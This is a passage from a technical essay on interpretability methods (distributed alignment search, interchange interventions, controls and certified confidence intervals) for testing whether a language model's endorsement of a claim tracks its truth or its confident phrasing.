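4. Draw a base and a source prompt, and use the graph to calculate the output that the base should give once the variable has its source value.
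5. Run both prompts, rotate their activations, copy the first k coordinates from source to base, rotate back and let the network finish.
6. Measure how far the output is from the graph's prediction (the cross-entropy) and adjust R by gradient descent. The network's own weights stay fixed.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the error stops falling, then calculate IIA on new pairs.

A subspace can score perfectly for a variable that the network has not yet computed. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when a single word differs, such as "taxi" and "car". They searched for a subspace that encodes the relation between the two words and found one that scored 100%. A further search split that subspace into one part for each word, with scores of up to 98%. The network had stored the two words separately and had not yet worked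 out the relation. Similarly, a subspace that looks like E could hold stored knowledge and phrasing separately, for the model to combine later.

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the search to learn k as well, and used it to compare four graphs on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. When asked whether a price fell between two bounds, Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. Two of the graphs contained a variable for whether the price was above the lower bound, and both reached an IIA of 85% or more, against about 50% for a random rotation. The other two, which used the midpoint of the range or the range as a whole, peaked at around 72%, against a random baseline of 60%. The five graphs of truth and phrasing need the same kind of comparison, with a baseline for each graph.

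### What the five graphs predict

The base is "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia", with K = −3 and the invented coefficients used earlier. In the phrasing swap, the source is a confident claim about something else, such as "I'm sure Lima is the capital of Peru", and the researcher copies only the part of the state that carries phrasing. In the E swap, the source is "I'm sure Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the researcher copies only E. The last column gives the chance that the model gives a particular answer to an unrelated question on which it is undecided.

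| Graph | Endorses Sydney, no swap | After the phrasing swap | After the E swap | Unrelated question after the phrasing swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Separate effects | 5% | 18% | 5% | 50% |
| Phrasing as evidence | 5% | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| Weighting | 8% | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| Common source | 5% | 18% | 5% | 62% |

Each graph has a different row. If phrasing affected the answer both directly and through E, swapping E would give a figure between 5% and 18%.

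The phrasing swap adds little to what rewording the prompt already shows, because rewording is itself an intervention on P. The swap is mainly useful for locating the state that carries phrasing. The E swap adds new information because it shows whether phrasing acts as evidence or has a separate effect.

The gap between 18% and 35% depends on the invented coefficients, and a weighting graph with a smaller w would also give 18%. Researchers should therefore fit each graph's coefficients to ordinary prompts. They should also run the swaps at several values of K, because only the weighting graph's shift shrinks as K rises.

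Most of these differences would not show up in IIA. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it rejects the Sydney claim at 5%, 18% and 35%, so all five graphs score 100%. A better measure is the average squared difference between L in the network and L in the graph. If the phrasing-as-evidence graph is correct, the phrasing swap moves L to −1.5. The truth-only graph is then off by 1.5, a squared error of 2.25, and the weighting graph is off by 0.9, a squared error of 0.81.

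### Prompts, controls and measures

The hardest part is finding E with a search that doesn't assume the conclusion. Activations near the last layer contain L, the log-odds of the answer. A search trained to make swapping E raise endorsement from 5% to 18% would find L there and label it E, even in a model where phrasing affects endorsement without going through E.

Researchers should therefore train the search on claims that do not differ in tone. They could word every claim neutrally and vary E by using both true and false claims and adding a plain report to some prompts, such as "Parliament voted last year to move the capital to Sydney". If they varied only whether the claims were true, the search might find K instead of E. Tone does not change K in any of the graphs, so swapping K would have no effect and would wrongly favour separate effects. Once the search has found a subspace that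 carries both stored knowledge and the report, the researchers freeze it and run the E swap on hedged and confident claims.

Researchers should swap the internal states before the model receives a question. Both prompts can continue with the same neutral words after the claim, so that the swap copies states between identical tokens. The model then answers one question about the claim and another about a consequence of it, such as which city the parliament sits in.

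The claims should cover a wide range of K, and each should appear in several pairs of wordings, such as "I think" and "I'm sure". Half of the source claims for the phrasing swap should be true and half false, so that truth is not correlated with tone. Some confidence markers should appear only in the final test.

| Control | Expected result if the method works |
|---|---|
| E from a prompt with a plain report | Endorsement rises, and so do answers that follow from the claim |
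| Source with the same tone as the base | The phrasing swap changes nothing |
| Random subspace of the same size | Little or no change |
| Same swap at a token before the claim | No change |
| Tone changed only in an unrelated sentence | E stays the same |
| Same search on a copy of the model with random weights | No success on new claims |
| Further search inside E for separate K and phrasing parts | None found, if E is a single estimate |

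The outcome should be the model's log-odds, averaged over questions about Sydney and questions about Canberra so that a bias towards "yes" cancels out. Using log-odds also avoids the randomness of sampled answers.

### The nearest experiments

None of the swap experiments described here varies truth and phrasing independently, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one that does. The closest ones involve facts about cities and the beliefs of characters in a story.

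*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods for finding variables inside language models. It fixes the base and source prompts in advance and scores most tasks by IIA. Distributed alignment search was the best method overall. The table below compares its scores with those from swapping the whole activation vector. Each cell gives the average over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

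| Variable | Model | Distributed alignment search | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | Llama 3.1 8B | 77% (91%) | 46% (68%) |
| Continent of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 75% (83%) | 53% (62%) |
| Country of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% (64%) | 47% (53%) |
| Carried 1 in two-digit addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54% (65%) | 35% (45%) |
| Carried 1 in two-digit addition | Gemma 2 2B | 31% (35%) | 29% (35%) |

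Even for a city's country, which is close to what K stands for, the best layer reached only 64%. Half of the prompts in that task ask about a different attribute, and a correct swap should leave those answers unchanged. An experiment on truth and phrasing also needs such prompts, because without them a subspace that just overwrites the answer would score well.

Gemma's scores for the carried 1 were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use such a variable, or may represent it in a way that no rotation can isolate. A failed search for E would be just as hard to interpret.

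Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They asked Llama 3 70B what a character believes a container holds, then replaced its state at the final colon of the base prompt with the state from a source prompt. In one example, the base answer was coffee and the source answer was tea. Swapping the state after layer 56 gave "tea", as if the swap had carried over the answer itself. Swapping it at any layer from 34 to 52 gave "beer", which neither prompt would produce. At those layers, the state seems to record which of the story's drinks to look up, and beer is in that place in the base story. The state at the same token can therefore hold a step of the reasoning in the middle layers and the finished answer later on, so a search for E should not rely on late layers.

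The result for "tea" held in all 80 cases, and the result for "beer" was also consistent. However, a character's belief in these stories follows from the text, so the experiment does not show how the model represents its own estimate of whether a claim is true.

### Taking the labels from the model

Distributed alignment search needs a correct output for every swap, which researchers usually get from an algorithm that solves the task. This works better for addition than for studying model errors. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) replace the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. For a multiple-choice question, the list contains the option labels, and the rule says the base should take on the source's probabilities. The method reads those probabilities from the frozen model, so it needs no correct answers.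 It learns a subspace, which they call a carrier, in which swaps follow the rule.

With equal data and training, the method matched distributed alignment search on the multiple-choice task where the two were compared. In 111 pairs of school science questions, Gemma 2 2B had answered the source question wrongly. After the swap, it gave that wrong answer to the base question 86% of the time with carriers trained on the model's own probabilities, and 72% with carriers trained on the correct answers.

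This suits claims like the one about Sydney, where the model's own leaning matters rather than the right answer. But a carrier that moves the model's whole set of answer probabilities may carry L, including any direct effect of tone. Researchers would still have to train the carrier on neutral wording and plain reports to find E.

Muratore and Mathis can also request a specific answer without a source prompt, by learning an edit inside the carrier. The model gave the requested answer 95% of the time when the edit targeted the position of the right option, but only 64% of the time when it targeted the carried 1, where chance is 50%. If this method worked for E, researchers could set E to −3, −1.5, 0 and so on, and check whether the log-odds of endorsement rise one for one with it, as L = E requires.

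### Flexible alignments can fit almost any graph

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function, then any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
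- Different inputs lead to different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

If every activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can in effect look up both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer and produce an activation that yields it. Because the map does this computation, a high score provides no evidence about the network.

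In their experiments with non-linear maps, language models with random weights scored close to 100% on a task about who receives an object in a sentence. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, one such map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model could not do the task until about step 3,000. With maps this flexible, all five graphs of truth and phrasing would fit any model.

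Restricting the map to rotations helps but is not a complete defence. In the Pythia model, the scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability but were sometimes higher than its accuracy. Earlier, Geiger and colleagues found that their search could not raise the score of a random network with a small hidden layer, but could once that layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. For Alpaca, the rotation alone has 16.8 million adjustable parameters. It is therefore essential to run a control with random weights and to use the same number of dimensions for every graph.

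The other safeguard is to test the map on new claims. Sutter and colleagues' scores fell sharply when they tested their non-linear maps on names that had not appeared in training. In experiments on truth and phrasing, researchers should hold out entire claims, because a map that had memorised that Sydney is not the capital of Australia could do well on new wordings of that claim.

A rotation may also be too restrictive if the model does not represent E linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no causal variable was known to have a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. A linear search is therefore a reasonable start, though nobody has shown that the model represents E linearly.

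### States that the model never enters

A swap combines part of one state with the rest of another, and the result may be a state that no prompt would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose that all natural states, meaning those that prompts produce, lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. The paper proves that swapping coordinates exhaustively produces points outside almost any shape. It also reports that three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, produce states that diverge from the natural ones.

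The divergence is harmless if it does not affect the rest of the network, but it can activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which adding the average difference between two classes changed the classification of one input. The change came entirely from a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. The test appeared to confirm that the direction separates the classes, but it did not show how the circuit normally separates them.

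To address this, Grant and colleagues add a training term that pulls each swapped state towards the average natural state with the same variable values. In a language model, a small weight on this term brought swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, it also helped alignments transfer to new classes. They stress that the term reduces the risk but does not remove it, and that they have no general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence.

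The proposed experiment has an advantage here because the swapped states have natural counterparts. The phrasing swap should produce a state close to the one after "I'm sure Sydney is the capital of Australia". The E swap should produce a state close to the one after a hedged claim accompanied by a report that raises endorsement equally. Researchers can measure how far each swapped state is from its natural counterpart and check whether the two lead to the same answers to other questions.

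### Honest intervals

Most swap studies give a single score, often after looking at results along the way. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an estimate of an average over a stated population of prompts and swaps. For n independent swaps, each scored between 0 and 1, the interval extends on either side of the average by

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 5% and 1,000 swaps, that is 4.3 percentage points. This holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. To allow stopping at any moment, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which widens the interval to 9.5 points.

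A more efficient method bets against each possible value of the true score as results arrive. The researcher rules out a value once the winnings from betting against it exceed 1/δ times the stake, which happens sooner when the results vary less. In a test on GPT-2 Small, Asiaee needed 102 swaps to certify that a set of 13 attention heads restored at least 90% of a behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 using the simpler intervals.

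When researchers search many places for E, the best of the noisy scores is usually too high. Five graphs, 30 layers and four token positions make 600 comparisons, and dividing δ by 600 widens the fixed-size interval from 4.3 to 7.1 points. If the researchers choose the layer and position on one set of claims and test on another, only five comparisons remain, and the interval is 5.1 points. Squared errors in log-odds have no upper limit, so the researchers would have to cap them and rescale them to between 0 and 1 before using this interval.

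The formulas also assume independent draws. A thousand swaps among 20 capitals repeat the same few claims, so the effective sample is much smaller than a thousand. Researchers should draw many claims and use each one rarely.

The choice of swaps matters as much as their number. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a pruned version of it, and the two agreed 99% of the time when each internal coordinate had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time at 50%. A graph of truth and phrasing could score well on questions about famous capitals, where tone hardly changes the answer, and badly on questions about obscure ones. Asiaee also notes that an interval cannot show whether the score measures the right thing. For example, a precise estimate for a subspace that holds L would give no information about E.
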